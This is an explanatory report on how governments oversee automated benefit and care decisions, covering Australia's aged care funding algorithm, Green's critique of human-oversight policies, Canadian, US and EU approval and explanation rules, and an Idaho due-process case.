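The department argues mainly from consistency. It states in its papers that the three-layer method gives people with similar characteristics and functional needs the same level of funding. It has also described aged care funding as limited and standardisation as a way to share it equitably, EconoTimes reports. Rae has defended the reforms by saying that the previous system allocated A$4 billion incorrectly. Davy accepts that this may be true but replies that correcting such errors does not give older Australians a system they can understand, question and contest. The A$4 billion figure also depends on how the government defined a correct allocation. If it only compared the old funding levels with those the new algorithm would give, the figure would show that the two systems produce different results, but not which one is correct.

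As evidence that the algorithm is sound, the department cites 22,000 live trials in 2023 and more than 200,000 assessments completed in 2024–25, which informed later changes to it. Liao, however, reports evidence at the Senate hearing that the algorithm was never trialled before its introduction. Both can be true, because the 2023 trial tested the IAT's questions. Assessors tried them out on 22,002 older people, and the department wanted the answers to help build a funding algorithm. Such a trial can show whether the questions work in practice, but not whether an algorithm that did not yet exist in its final form would give people the right level.

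The department commissioned Taylor Fry, an actuarial consultancy, to review independently whether the trial data were fit for developing a classification system. The review did not examine the modelling. It noted that assessors had used three of the instruments, two for incontinence and one for depression, in under 3% of assessments, probably because few participants met the criteria for them. Assessors also rarely used the cognition tests during the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them. An algorithm built on these data would have had less evidence about people with memory problems than one would expect from the total of 22,002.

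Taylor Fry assumed that a human might still make the final funding decision, and described this as an important consideration and a limit on its opinion. It did not assess whether the system would perform well enough to remove the human decision-maker. The consultants also thought it prudent to run a classification system for a period without letting it affect anyone's funding. The data review therefore does not support the step the government took in October 2025.

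Each of the 11 instruments has its own error rate, and an article in Aged Care Insite, a trade publication, argues that these errors compound when the IAT combines them. That isn't always true, because independent errors in opposite directions can partly cancel. The article's stronger point is that no studies show how well the assessments predict which services people go on to use or how they fare. Without such studies, it is hard to tell how good the algorithm is, or whether it systematically gives less funding than experts would.

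The IAT's consistency is also in some doubt. The algorithm treats identical answers identically, but two assessors may record different answers for the same person. The woman who says that she manages may get a low level for that reason. An assessor who has learned which answers lead to a higher level might also adjust them in favour of someone she thinks the rule has failed. With an override, the assessor would have had to give a reason that an auditor could read later. Because the department forbids overrides, assessors may instead use some discretion in ways that nobody can detect.

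### The review figures

People who disagree with their level can ask the department in writing to reconsider it within 28 days of receiving the decision. Liao reports 989 requests for review in the seven months or so from November 2025 to early June 2026, compared with 170 in all of 2024–25 under the old system. The monthly rate was therefore roughly ten times higher. Some increase would be likely after any large reform, particularly one in the news. Davy reports about 800 requests by late March, so the rate seems to have roughly halved after that, perhaps because the first wave had passed.

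The department had finalised 606 of the requests by early June.

| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| Decision affirmed | 92 |
| Decision varied or set aside | 132 |
| Request withdrawn | 215 |
| No legal standing | 102 |
| Finalised, but outcome not given | 65 |

Reviewers thus changed 132 (59%) of the 224 decisions that they are known to have either affirmed or changed. The error rate across all IAT assessments should be far lower, because people ask for a review when they think their level is too low. At the 2024–25 pace of about 200,000 assessments a year, there would have been about 117,000 in seven months, and fewer than 1% of them would have led to a request.

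Dividing 132 by 117,000 (about 0.1%) does not give the true rate either. Many people with a wrong level will never have asked for a review, because they did not suspect a mistake, did not know they could object or were too ill to try. People whose level was too high had no reason to complain. The 215 withdrawn requests are also ambiguous, since some people may have got what they wanted another way and others may have given up. Another 383 requests were still open.

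A changed decision also does not necessarily mean that the algorithm was at fault. A reviewer may change a level because the assessor recorded something incorrectly or because new medical evidence has arrived. Conversely, if reviewers have to apply the same criteria as delegates, they will affirm a level that follows from the Rules even when it is clinically absurd, so some of the 92 affirmed decisions may be examples of what the critics are complaining about. Although the figures are good evidence that reviews found many decisions worth changing, they are very weak evidence of how often the rule itself fails.

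### What the Ombudsman found and did not test

In April 2026, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, announced an investigation of the IAT. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) supported the investigation and called human oversight, transparency and review essential to protecting older people. The Ombudsman's report of 26 October 2026 concluded that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. According to EconoTimes's summary, assessors could not change a result even when they judged it clinically inappropriate, and public information did not adequately explain how answers produced results.

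The Ombudsman also found that the department had not complied with two recommendations of the Robodebt inquiry. The first, on explaining and reviewing automated decisions, concerned steps the department could have taken itself, such as publishing the algorithm in full. The second was about a body to audit those decisions. Faulting the department for this one seems a little harsh, because the inquiry had asked the Commonwealth as a whole to consider such a body.

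The Ombudsman wrote that, without more transparency, the IAT was a "technological black box". The department had said in an October 2025 email that independent experts could scrutinise the algorithm because it was "not a black box model". The disagreement is partly about what "black box" means. The department's staff could read the formula, so it was not opaque in the way that some predictive models are. But the department acknowledged in the same email that the Rules left out the regression equations of the third layer, so an outsider could not calculate anyone's level from the Rules alone.

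The department did not publish information about the funding algorithm until 6 October 2026, eleven months after the system began and less than three weeks before the Ombudsman's report. The Ombudsman welcomed this but said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use the information to reproduce assessment results. Reproduction is the right test because the argument that rules are easier to inspect than people depends on outsiders being able to run a case through the rule. For most of its first year, the IAT was as rigid as a fixed rule but lacked the ease of inspection that is one of a fixed rule's main advantages.

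The Ombudsman pointed out that the department's trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. But the Ombudsman did not examine whether the algorithm's levels were clinically right, or work out how many people had the wrong level. The report therefore provides strong evidence about how the department ran and explained the system, but does not show which column of the table of 1,000 cases the IAT resembles. Supporters of fixed rules can still maintain that the algorithm is right more often than assessors would be, and critics can maintain the reverse, but neither side has the data to prove its claim.

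### Attempts to bring judgement back

The government has responded to complaints mostly by adjusting the system around the algorithm. On 3 June 2026 it announced a priority pathway for people with motor neurone disease, after the IAT had repeatedly failed to identify rapidly worsening cases as urgent. This is a strong example for supporters of a fixed rule, because one amendment helps everyone with the disease, including those whose assessor would never have used an override. But the change took seven months, which is a long time for someone with that illness. If assessors had been allowed to override the IAT and record their reasons, a cluster of overrides for one diagnosis might have revealed the gap much sooner.

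HelloCare's *Government quietly tweaks aged care algorithm rules, but the fundamental problem remains* (2026) reported later in June that the government had changed how assessment errors can be corrected, and argued that this was not enough. It mentions a 91-year-old Melbourne man who died during a ten-month wait that the algorithm had treated as acceptable. The government has also created a way to escalate complex cases where the funding level does not seem to match the person's needs. Liao explains that assessors can change the inputs, but the algorithm still determines the level. This helps if an answer was wrong or incomplete, but an honest assessor has nothing to change if all the answers were right and the formula gave them too little weight.

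Two proposals would go further. Senator Anne Ruston, the opposition's aged care spokesperson, introduced a bill to restore the override. The Ombudsman recommended legislation with a somewhat different test, and the department merely noted the recommendation.

| Route | Who could act | When | What could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalation pathway, already in place | Assessors | The level does not seem to match the needs in a complex case | The answers |
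| Ombudsman's recommendation | Assessment delegates | The outcome is clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests | The decision |
| Ruston's bill | Qualified assessors | Their clinical judgement is that the result is wrong | The algorithm's result |

Ruston's bill would also require notices to explain how the IAT was used, and would give anyone assessed since 1 November 2025 a right to reassessment if they believe the algorithm got it wrong. Twenty-one federal politicians from several parties signed an open letter calling for human oversight to return. Liao described the bill as still before the Senate, but the Change.org petition states that the Senate has since passed it and the government is blocking it in the House of Representatives.

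Either proposal would restore some of the inconsistency that the fixed rule was meant to remove. "Best interests" is a particularly generous test, since more care would be in the interests of nearly everyone who applies. Legislators could limit the inconsistency by requiring written reasons and having auditors compare how often different assessors depart from the algorithm. An assessor who raised every third client by a level would then be easy to find, and a reason that appeared in hundreds of files would be grounds for amending the formula.

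The Senate's Community Affairs References Committee is conducting a wider inquiry into Support at Home. Its terms of reference, set out in *Support at Home Program* (2025), include access to services, co-payments, hardship and the effects on First Nations communities. They do not mention the IAT by name, but they allow for "any other related matters". The committee was due to report on 24 November 2026. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's July submission to the committee, *Inquiry into the Support at Home Program* (2026), identified problems in the program's design and administration and argued for a "preventive reset".

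The government expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027. It has also announced an independent review of how the IAT sets funding levels and priority, and plans to publish the report and table it in Parliament in the first half of 2027. That review could settle the question the Ombudsman left open, but it would need a random sample of assessments, including undisputed ones, and at least two clinicians to assess each person without knowing the algorithm's result. If the clinicians agreed with each other much more often than with the algorithm, the case for an override would be strong. If they disagreed with each other as often as with the algorithm, the department would have better evidence for its fixed rule than it has produced so far.

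## The case for oversight by institutions before and after a system is adopted

Supporters of institutional oversight think a review like the one Australia plans for its aged care algorithm should come before a system is used, not after. They want legislatures, auditors, courts and the agency's own leaders to control the whole system, from the decision to adopt it until its retirement. They argue that the dispute over overrides starts too late, because if nobody knows how often an algorithm is wrong, the agency has no sound basis for allowing or forbidding overrides and should not yet be using the algorithm on people who depend on the result.

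### What 41 policies require

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) gives the most developed version of this argument. Green examined 41 documents from around the world on how people should oversee government algorithms: 23 laws and bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about American tools that score the risk posed by criminal defendants or the risk to children in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. He sorted the documents by their main principle.

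| Principle | Documents | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means | 20, all laws or bills | Article 22 of the GDPR |
| Stress that an official keeps discretion | 14 | Canada's directive, court rulings on sentencing in Indiana and Wisconsin |
| Require "meaningful" human input | 7 | Washington State's law on facial recognition |

Green thinks all three fail. Restrictions on solely automated decisions miss most of the controversial systems, which already have a person in the process, and an agency can technically comply with such a law by having someone approve decisions without reviewing them. Discretion does not help if officials use it badly. None of the seven documents precisely defined "meaningful" input, though the UK regulator's draft criteria have since gone further.

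### Green's two flaws

The first flaw, according to Green, is that people mostly cannot do what these policies require. He supports this largely with experiments, but also with a separate argument. Agencies adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes, even though judging whether a prediction is right can be harder than making one.

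This argument is strongest when the official and the algorithm have the same information, and weaker when the official can get information the algorithm lacks, as a clerk with payslips could have under Robodebt. Green himself mentions an evaluation in Allegheny County that found staff overrode many of the tool's errors.

The second flaw is that a promise of human oversight makes a bad system look acceptable. Green's main example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a commercial risk score, when sentencing. The court worried about errors and bias in the score but relied on judges' discretion to deal with them. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that there is no reason to use a score that cannot change any sentence, and that the court's worries still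 apply to one that can.

Human oversight can also shift blame from the people who choose a system to the people who operate it. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the system's vendors blamed its operators. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the vendors more responsible than the detective, because they chose to use such a system. Similarly, Austria's employment service praised its job-seeker algorithm as objective and precise, but called it a mere "second opinion" when critics objected.

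Better-trained reviewers would not fix this second flaw. If a system's purpose is unjust, catching its errors only makes it serve that purpose more accurately, and the agency's leaders become harder to criticise.

### Justification first, then public approval

Green proposes requiring an agency to go through two stages before it uses an algorithm for high-stakes decisions. He does not want to abolish human review or ban algorithms in general.

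In the first stage, the agency explains in writing why the algorithm is appropriate. Some uses should be off limits however accurate the algorithm becomes, and Green includes police facial recognition among them. For other uses, whether an algorithm is appropriate depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. An algorithm counts as trustworthy only if rigorous tests show that it is accurate and fair at the task, and if its code, training data and development are open to inspection. The evidence must be stronger when the stakes are higher.

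| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| More trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only the algorithm decides | Mainly or only people decide, with the algorithm's help if research shows a benefit |
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only people decide, with the algorithm's help if research shows a benefit | Only people decide |

Supporters of a fixed rule would presumably put aged care funding in the left-hand column, and their critics would put it in the right. But the Australian algorithm hardly belonged in the top row when it began, because its trials had been limited and part of its formula was unpublished.

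If the agency wants people and the algorithm to work together, it must also show that they can. Green suggests testing members of the public in a laboratory first, because this is quick and cheap, then testing the officials who would use the system. Researchers could insert claims with known errors into the queue of the benefits officer who has 90 seconds per claim, and count how many she catches. Green would have the agency assume that oversight does not work until evidence shows that it does. After launch, the agency would keep monitoring, for example by checking overrides for racial disparities.

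In the second stage, the agency publishes its justification and waits for the public or a democratically accountable body to approve it. Green's model for local government is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to report on a surveillance technology's uses and effects, discuss the report at an open meeting and get the City Council's approval before using it. For state and federal agencies, he suggests a version of notice-and-comment, the American procedure in which an agency publishes a draft regulation and responds to public comments. This is a much weaker check than council approval, because the agency still makes the final decision, subject to review by the courts.

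In 2022 Green found no policy that required agencies to test how people and an algorithm work together before using it. Guidance has changed a little since then. *Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, 2026), a study of 37 UK and EU documents, describes a UK testing framework that recommends, but does not require, checking whether overrides work and whether non-technical users can spot false or biased output.

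### Cost, delay, capture and expertise

Critics can object that institutional oversight would be expensive and slow. Green does not discuss either problem at length, but he would require it only for applications whose stakes are above a certain threshold, so a tool that sorts incoming post would not need a council vote.

Delaying a system to review it can harm people if the system is better than the old process. Suppose officials now wrongly refuse 500 people a benefit each month and a new system would wrongly refuse only 300. A six-month review would then lead to 1,200 more wrong refusals. If the new system would wrongly refuse 700, however, the same review would prevent 1,200 wrong refusals, and far more if the agency then dropped the system. The review is meant to find out whether the system is an improvement. Delay is a stronger objection to reviewing every later change. A public vote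 on Australia's priority pathway for motor neurone disease, for example, could have made patients wait even longer. A legislature could avoid this by letting agencies suspend or soften a system immediately and requiring approval only for changes that make it harsher.

Capture is a more serious problem, because the agency that wants the system also writes the justification, often with help from the vendor. An experiment in Yorke's study suggests how much discretion this gives the agency. It used GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to sort 1,200 questions put to UK prime ministers into 21 policy topics, under eight reasonable configurations. Accuracy against human labels ranged only from 68.2% to 70.3%, yet 24.3% of the questions received different labels depending on the configuration. Leaving out the questions on which the configurations disagreed raised the main configuration's accuracy from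 69.6% to 79.0% without changing any labels, and an agency could report either figure.

Yorke also tried a rule that sent uncertain answers to a human reviewer. With the same threshold, it flagged between 0.9% and 41.0% of answers, depending on the configuration. An agency that promises human review of uncertain cases could therefore be sending reviewers two cases in five or almost none. The experiment covered one model and a task very different from benefits work, and the method of extracting the confidence scores probably explains part of the range. Still, the result is a good reason for someone outside the agency to choose the tests, or at least repeat them.

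Legislators may also lack the expertise to judge the evidence. They can hire auditors to assess the statistics, and they are well placed to answer the political question of whether the state should use a score at all. Green admits that achieving robust public participation remains "an open challenge".

A harder objection is that elected bodies may approve a harmful system because it is popular. Robodebt promised large savings at the expense of people whom many voters distrusted, and a parliament might well have voted for it. Green's reply would have to rest on the first stage, in which the agency publishes a justification for the system. The Robodebt inquiry found that government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging did not accord with social security law. The agency would have had to address that legal question before anyone received a debt notice, although the safeguard would have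 worked only if the agency answered honestly.

### Canada's impact assessment

Canada has put much of Green's first stage into practice, but little of his second. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* binds most federal departments. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that the directive covers systems that support an official's decision as well as those that make it, so a department cannot avoid the directive by having an official make the final decision.

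The department must complete a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2026), the questionnaire has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about measures to reduce the risk, worth up to 77. The team should fill it in at the start of the design phase, and again before launch to check that the answers describe the system it built. The team then publishes the second version. The score determines the system's level, which determines the department's duties. The table below gives the main duties in the directive's 2023 text, which the government amended in June 2025.

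| Level | Expected impact | Share of points | Outside experts | Who may decide | Who must approve the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none, reversible and brief | 0–25% | None | Software alone | Nobody |
| II | Moderate, likely reversible and short-term | 26–50% | At least one | Software alone | Nobody |
| III | High, hard to reverse and ongoing | 51–75% | At least one | A person makes the final decision | The department's deputy head |
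| IV | Very high, irreversible | 76–100% | At least two | A person makes the final decision | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

Other duties increase with the level. A department does not have to announce a Level I system, but from Level II it must tell people in plain language that software takes part in the decision. At Levels III and IV it must also publish a description of the system. Staff need no special training at Level I, while at Level IV they take recurring courses and the department must have a way to verify completion. A general explanation of common results on a website is enough at Level I, but at Level IV anyone refused a benefit must receive an explanation with the decision.

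Suppose a department plans to use a model to find overpaid unemployment benefit, and the department's answers add up to 95 risk points. This is 56% of the maximum, which puts the system at Level III. But if the department also scores at least 80% of the mitigation points (62 or more), it can deduct 15% from its risk score. That leaves about 81 points, or 48%, which lowers the system to Level II. At that level, software may make the final decision, and the deputy head no longer has to approve the system.

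The deduction rewards departments for taking precautions, but it can also exempt them from one of the most important ones, ministerial approval. A project with the deduction needs about 151 of the 169 risk points to reach Level IV, the only level at which ministers must approve it. A department can earn the full deduction without scoring anything for consultation, which counts for only 10 of the 77 mitigation points. The instructions also tell teams to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know an answer, so a department that knows less about its system can end up with a lower risk score.

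Some evidence suggests that departments comply. Kaye (2024) reports in *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved* that the employment and transport agencies, Veterans Affairs and the federal police had all used the process. In one completed assessment from the Government of Canada, the deduction reduced the risk score from 54 to 46, and the system was placed at Level II. The assessment's 37 mitigation points would not earn the deduction under today's scoring.

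The power to stop a system rests with the executive. A deputy head can refuse a Level III system, the Treasury Board can refuse one at Level IV, and the Secretariat oversees compliance. Parliament does not vote on individual systems. Published assessments are also poor evidence of whether the process stops systems, because a department that drops a project during design may never publish one.

### The US rules for high-impact AI

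In April 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget issued Memorandum M-25-21, which set rules for federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or otherwise significant effect on someone's rights or safety. These decisions include those about access to important federal benefits.

Before using such a system, an agency must test it and write an impact assessment, and someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment. The agency must also monitor the system, train its operators, provide for human oversight and offer affected people a way to appeal. The memorandum gave agencies a year to adopt these practices and told them to stop using high-impact AI that did not comply.

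The agency itself mostly decides whether to stop using a system. Its chief AI officer can waive a requirement if meeting it would increase overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer must report waivers and publish a summary, so outsiders can at least see that the agency has made an exception. But the same memorandum tells these officers to promote the use of AI, so they are not ideal judges of when to refuse it. The rules also do not bind the states, which run much of the American welfare system, including unemployment insurance and Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes.

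### Europe's fundamental-rights assessment

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires public bodies to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use most kinds of high-risk system. The assessment must describe how the body will use the system, how often and for how long, which groups the system is likely to affect, and what specific harm they might suffer. It must also cover the arrangements for human oversight and what the body will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. The body must update the assessment when any of this changes.

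A benefits agency would therefore have to record, for example, that people with irregular earnings face a higher risk of false debts. It would also have to describe its human oversight, but Article 27 does not require evidence that the oversight works, which Green considers most important. The agency then notifies a national supervisory authority of the results, but does not have to wait for permission to use the system.

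Yorke finds no universal requirement for independent approval in the UK and EU documents. For most high-risk uses on the AI Act's list, the company or public body that provides the system checks its own compliance. An agency must suspend use under certain risk conditions, and the national authority can order corrective action or withdrawal of the system. Member states decide how far to fine their own public bodies. Since the duties for the listed uses do not apply until December 2027, there is no record yet of how agencies comply with Article 27 or whether an assessment has led one to abandon a system.

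### Australia's planned law

In July 2026 Australia's federal government moved to regulate automated decisions, with the Attorney-General in charge, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. Australia is still deciding what kind of law to adopt.

The bill that independent MP Kate Chaney introduced in September is more specific. According to OPAX, it would generally prevent agencies from automating discretionary judgements, with some exceptions, and would impose stronger controls on high-risk uses. This resembles the right-hand column of Green's table. However, the bill could have a gap because it would regulate automation that other laws authorise. A government could first remove the discretion from the law, as the Aged Care Rules did for funding levels, and then automate what remained.

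From 10 December 2026, a narrower duty will require organisations to explain in their privacy policies how they use personal information in automated decisions that significantly affect people. HopgoodGanim Lawyers' *The looming December 2026 privacy changes* notes that this may apply even where a person makes the final decision. The duty does not give anyone a new power to stop a system. For now, a court can find a system unlawful and Parliament can change the law behind it, but the Ombudsman can only recommend changes.

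### Systems that institutions have stopped

Courts and legislatures provide the clearest cases of institutions stopping a system, usually after it was already in use. Australia's Federal Court found Robodebt unlawful after about three years. In February 2020 a Dutch court ruled against SyRI, a system that combined government records to flag possible welfare fraud. The court found that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life, partly because outsiders could not check how the system worked. Several American cities and states have banned or suspended police use of facial recognition or predictive policing, though Green notes that this took concerted local campaigns and that agencies resisted.

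Requiring approval in advance may change systems even when nobody formally vetoes them. Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025), in *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, interviewed six German officials. Some described cutting down projects before showing them to units with veto power, which handle matters such as data protection and security. The officials called this "self-censorship", and it may have removed useful features as well as dangerous ones.

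### Oversight across a system's life

*Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025) recommends involving people at every stage of a benefits system's life, from early planning, through purchase and use, until the system is retired, rather than relying on a single approval before launch. It recommends asking first whether an algorithm is appropriate at all. The report, written for two American advocacy groups, the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub, draws on a workshop with officials, experts, advocates and people who receive benefits.

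Benefit recipients would have a say in adoption, design, use and oversight. They may know things that no test of the software would reveal. For example, someone who does casual work could have told Robodebt's designers why averaging income would fail. Recipients are also likely to notice when a system that worked at launch starts to go wrong, because they receive its letters.

Unlike Green, Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban want people involved in individual decisions too, with enough time, training and information to overturn the software's results. They cite Green's article to support the claim that human oversight improves outcomes, although Green argues that most of the evidence is against it. They concede that existing research does not show which techniques work in benefits offices or what training reviewers need. They advise agencies to fund oversight properly and monitor whether it works.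 But an agency that adopts a system to save staff time may not want to use much of that time to check it.

### Why agents strain fixed approvals

An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using other software, without asking a person before each step. Suppose a benefits agency uses an agent to handle changes of address. The agent reads a claimant's email, searches the housing register, finds a second adult at the new address, recalculates the benefit and drafts a letter telling the claimant it will be reduced. The agency may have approved each tool the agent used, but nobody approved combining them to turn a change of address into a finding about who the claimant lives with.

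Approval at fixed points works when a system does roughly the same thing each day unless someone changes it. Canadian departments, for instance, must update their assessments on a schedule and whenever a system's functions or scope change. But an agent can use its tools in a new way without any such change. Even a much simpler system can vary on its own. When Yorke ran the same model five times with identical settings, 5.4% of the questions changed topic at least once.

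The number of actions is also a problem. If the agent handles 400 cases a day and takes five actions on each, it takes 2,000 actions a day. If only 1% of these raise a question for the data protection officer, the officer receives 20 questions a day, whereas a new project might previously have produced a few a month.

Schmitz and colleagues interviewed officials at three federal agencies, two state agencies and one municipal agency in Germany. Strong controls generally existed only where the law required them, and only one interviewee mentioned a dedicated AI body with formal authority. Project teams consulted the control units in response to specific events, such as a new project or a new kind of data, and oversight mostly ended after approval. Relations between the teams and the control units were often adversarial, but officials reported better results where specialists from different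 units worked on a project together.

Schmitz and colleagues conclude that AI agents worsen three existing problems. Agencies need continuous oversight, but they have separate units that act only on request. They need people who understand both the technology and the subject, such as benefits law. Departments also need to coordinate, because an agent may use databases belonging to several of them. Schmitz and colleagues propose moving much of the daily oversight to the departments that use the agents, with central coordination and some central control.

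It also offers three principles for designing the monitoring tools. Technical teams and subject experts should be able to use the tools separately, because agencies usually keep these groups apart. Officials without technical training should help design the screens they use to supervise an agent, so that a benefits officer sees "reduced payment because of second adult" instead of a log of database calls. Finally, the tools should work with old and partly manual systems, and hand over to a person where automated monitoring would miss too much.

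Six interviews are thin support for the study's claim of "strong evidence", particularly since all the officials came from an AI course that the study's first author coordinated. They also described how their agencies oversee ordinary digital projects, so the conclusions about AI agents are mostly inferred. The inference is plausible, but the proposal conflicts with another of the study's findings. The interviewees thought that staff outside the digital units generally had few digital skills, were often already overloaded, and saw supervising imperfect software as a burden. Asking these staff to supervise agents could put them in much the same position as the officer with 90 seconds per claim, unless whoever approves the agent also insists that they get enough time to supervise it.

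## The case for explaining each decision and allowing an appeal

An AI system will still get some cases wrong after an agency has tested it, published the results and won approval for it. Supporters of explanation and appeal are mainly concerned with the people in those cases. They think anyone who loses money or care because of a decision should be told why in plain terms, and should then be able to appeal to someone who can change it.

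People cannot defend themselves against reasons they do not know. A claimant who receives only a refusal has to guess whether the agency misread her payslip, lost a form or applied a rule she has never heard of. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer group BEUC, makes the same argument about credit, insurance and jobs.

Explanations should also make decisions more accurate, because the affected person knows things that aren't in any file. An official with plenty of time, or an auditor with the full code, may see a transfer of 150 in a claimant's bank records, but only the claimant knows that it was a loan from her sister. If the agency explains what it believed, she can point out what is wrong. Appeals also cost less than reviewing every file, since officials spend their time only on cases where somebody has a specific complaint.

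### Three ways to explain a refusal

Suppose this claimant applies for a benefit with a monthly income limit of 1,100. The agency records her income as 1,150, and its software refuses the claim. She earned 1,000, and the other 150 was the loan from her sister. The agency could quote the rule it applied, list the factors that weighed most, or give a counterfactual explanation, which states what would have had to be different for the decision to change.

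| Explanation | Wording of the notice | What she can work out |
|---|---|---|
| Rule applied | "We pay this benefit only to people with a monthly income of 1,100 or less." | The agency thinks she had more than 1,100, but not how much or from where |
| Factors that weighed most | "Your income decided the result. We counted wages of 1,000 and a bank transfer of 150." | The agency counted the loan |
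| Counterfactual | "We would have paid you if your income had been 50 lower." | She missed the limit by 50, but not which money put her over it |

She can see the error only from the list of factors, and only because the agency itemised the amounts. She would learn almost nothing from a list that ranked "income" first and "household size" second without amounts.

The counterfactual could even harm her if she asked her employer for fewer hours to earn 50 less and ended up poorer for no good reason. Telling her instead that she would have qualified without the transfer of 150 would have pointed her straight to the loan. Many changes would reverse the same refusal, so whether an explanation helps or harms depends heavily on which one the agency mentions.

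An agency using a rules-based system like this one can give the claimant the rule and every amount, so the claimant can redo the sum. If the agency uses a predictive model that nobody can interpret, it has to rely on describing which factors influenced the decision and what changes would have led to a different one, and it usually needs additional software to work these out.

None of the three explanations covers why a loan counts as income, even though she has to pay it back. Somebody at the agency or in the legislature chose to define income that way, and the software only applies the definition. To challenge it, she needs the agency to justify the definition and an appeal body that can reject it. If that body can check only whether the software added 1,000 and 150 correctly, she will lose.

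### What European law requires

The leading European ruling is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), from the Court of Justice of the European Union. A mobile phone company had refused a woman known as CK a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit-scoring firm Dun & Bradstreet rated her as a bad risk. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". Austria's data protection authority ordered the firm to explain more, but it went to court, arguing that the rest was a trade secret.

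The Court of Justice held that the GDPR gives people in CK's position a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The right is mainly meant to let them contest the decision, so the explanation must be concise and intelligible, and must let them understand which of their data the organisation used. Sending them a formula or describing every step of the calculation is not enough, and organisations cannot use complexity as an excuse. The court added that in a case like CK's it might be enough to give a counterfactual explanation, which says how far a change in her data would have led to a different result.

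By that standard, the agency might be allowed to tell the woman with the loan only that she missed the limit by 50. She could find the transfer by using a separate GDPR right to see the personal data an organisation holds about her, but only if she realised she needed to ask.

Austrian law had generally denied people access to their data when this would compromise a trade secret. The Court of Justice ruled out such blanket exclusions. An organisation that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to a court or the data protection authority, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. This matters for public agencies because many buy software from companies that would rather not reveal how it works.

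The GDPR right to an explanation covers decisions under Article 22, so it may not apply where an official plays a real part in the decision. Article 86 of the AI Act partly fills this gap. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, people can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Someone flagged for fraud by a model and then investigated by an official could use this right even though a human made the final decision.

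The right to an explanation under Article 86 of the AI Act applies only to systems on the Act's high-risk list, except those for critical infrastructure. EU or national law can create further exceptions, and the article does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right. AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024) points to another gap. A listed system is exempt from the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. An organisation could argue that its system qualifies for this exemption and so avoid having to give explanations under Article 86.

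The woman with the loan would probably have no right under Article 86, because the Act generally does not cover rules-based systems like the one in her case. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the article's starting date, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. The right may have little practical effect until December 2027, when the postponed duties for high-risk systems apply.

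### Idaho's unexplained budgets

In the United States, the Constitution forbids states from taking someone's property without due process of law, and courts treat an established benefit as property. Courts applied this principle to software in *K.W. v. Armstrong*, an Idaho case involving about 3,600 adults with developmental disabilities who receive care at home or in the community through Medicaid.

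The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) describes how the state set participants' budgets. An assessor visited each person and filled in a form of about six pages on needs such as feeding, mobility and toileting. The software began with a fixed sum and adjusted it for each answer. One participant's budget started at $24,476.75, fell by $3,190.68 because of her age and rose by $8,881.87 because of her living situation, before further adjustments.

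In July 2011 the state changed the fixed sum, the variables and their weights, and many people's budgets fell. The notices gave the new amount but no reason for the reduction, according to a case summary by Midpage. The court ordered the state to restore the old budgets until it could write an adequate notice, and then rejected the state's attempts to write one. The ACLU of Idaho's *Injunction will restore over $16 million in assistance* quotes Judge B. Lynn Winmill's objection that a proposed notice listed factors that might have affected a budget, not those that had. The woman with the loan would be in the same position if her notice said that income "may include wages, gifts, loans or interest". A federal appeals court upheld the order in 2015.

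Once the plaintiffs' lawyers could examine the budget tool, they found worse problems than the notices. The state had built the tool from only 733 of its initial 3,512 records, after discarding others that were wrong or incomplete. One gave a participant's budget as $24 million. A state manager estimated that the tool might set too low a budget for about 15% of participants, or some 540 people.

The state had once let staff reconsider budgets, and they raised 62% of those they reviewed, but the state later abolished this safeguard. As with the reviews of Australian care levels, this figure is not an overall error rate. In appeals over care plans, a hearing officer could uphold a decision or send it back but could not change a budget. Winmill ruled that the state "arbitrarily deprives participants of their property rights", according to the ACLU of Idaho's *Ruling Mandates Important Protections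 for Due Process Rights of Idahoans*.

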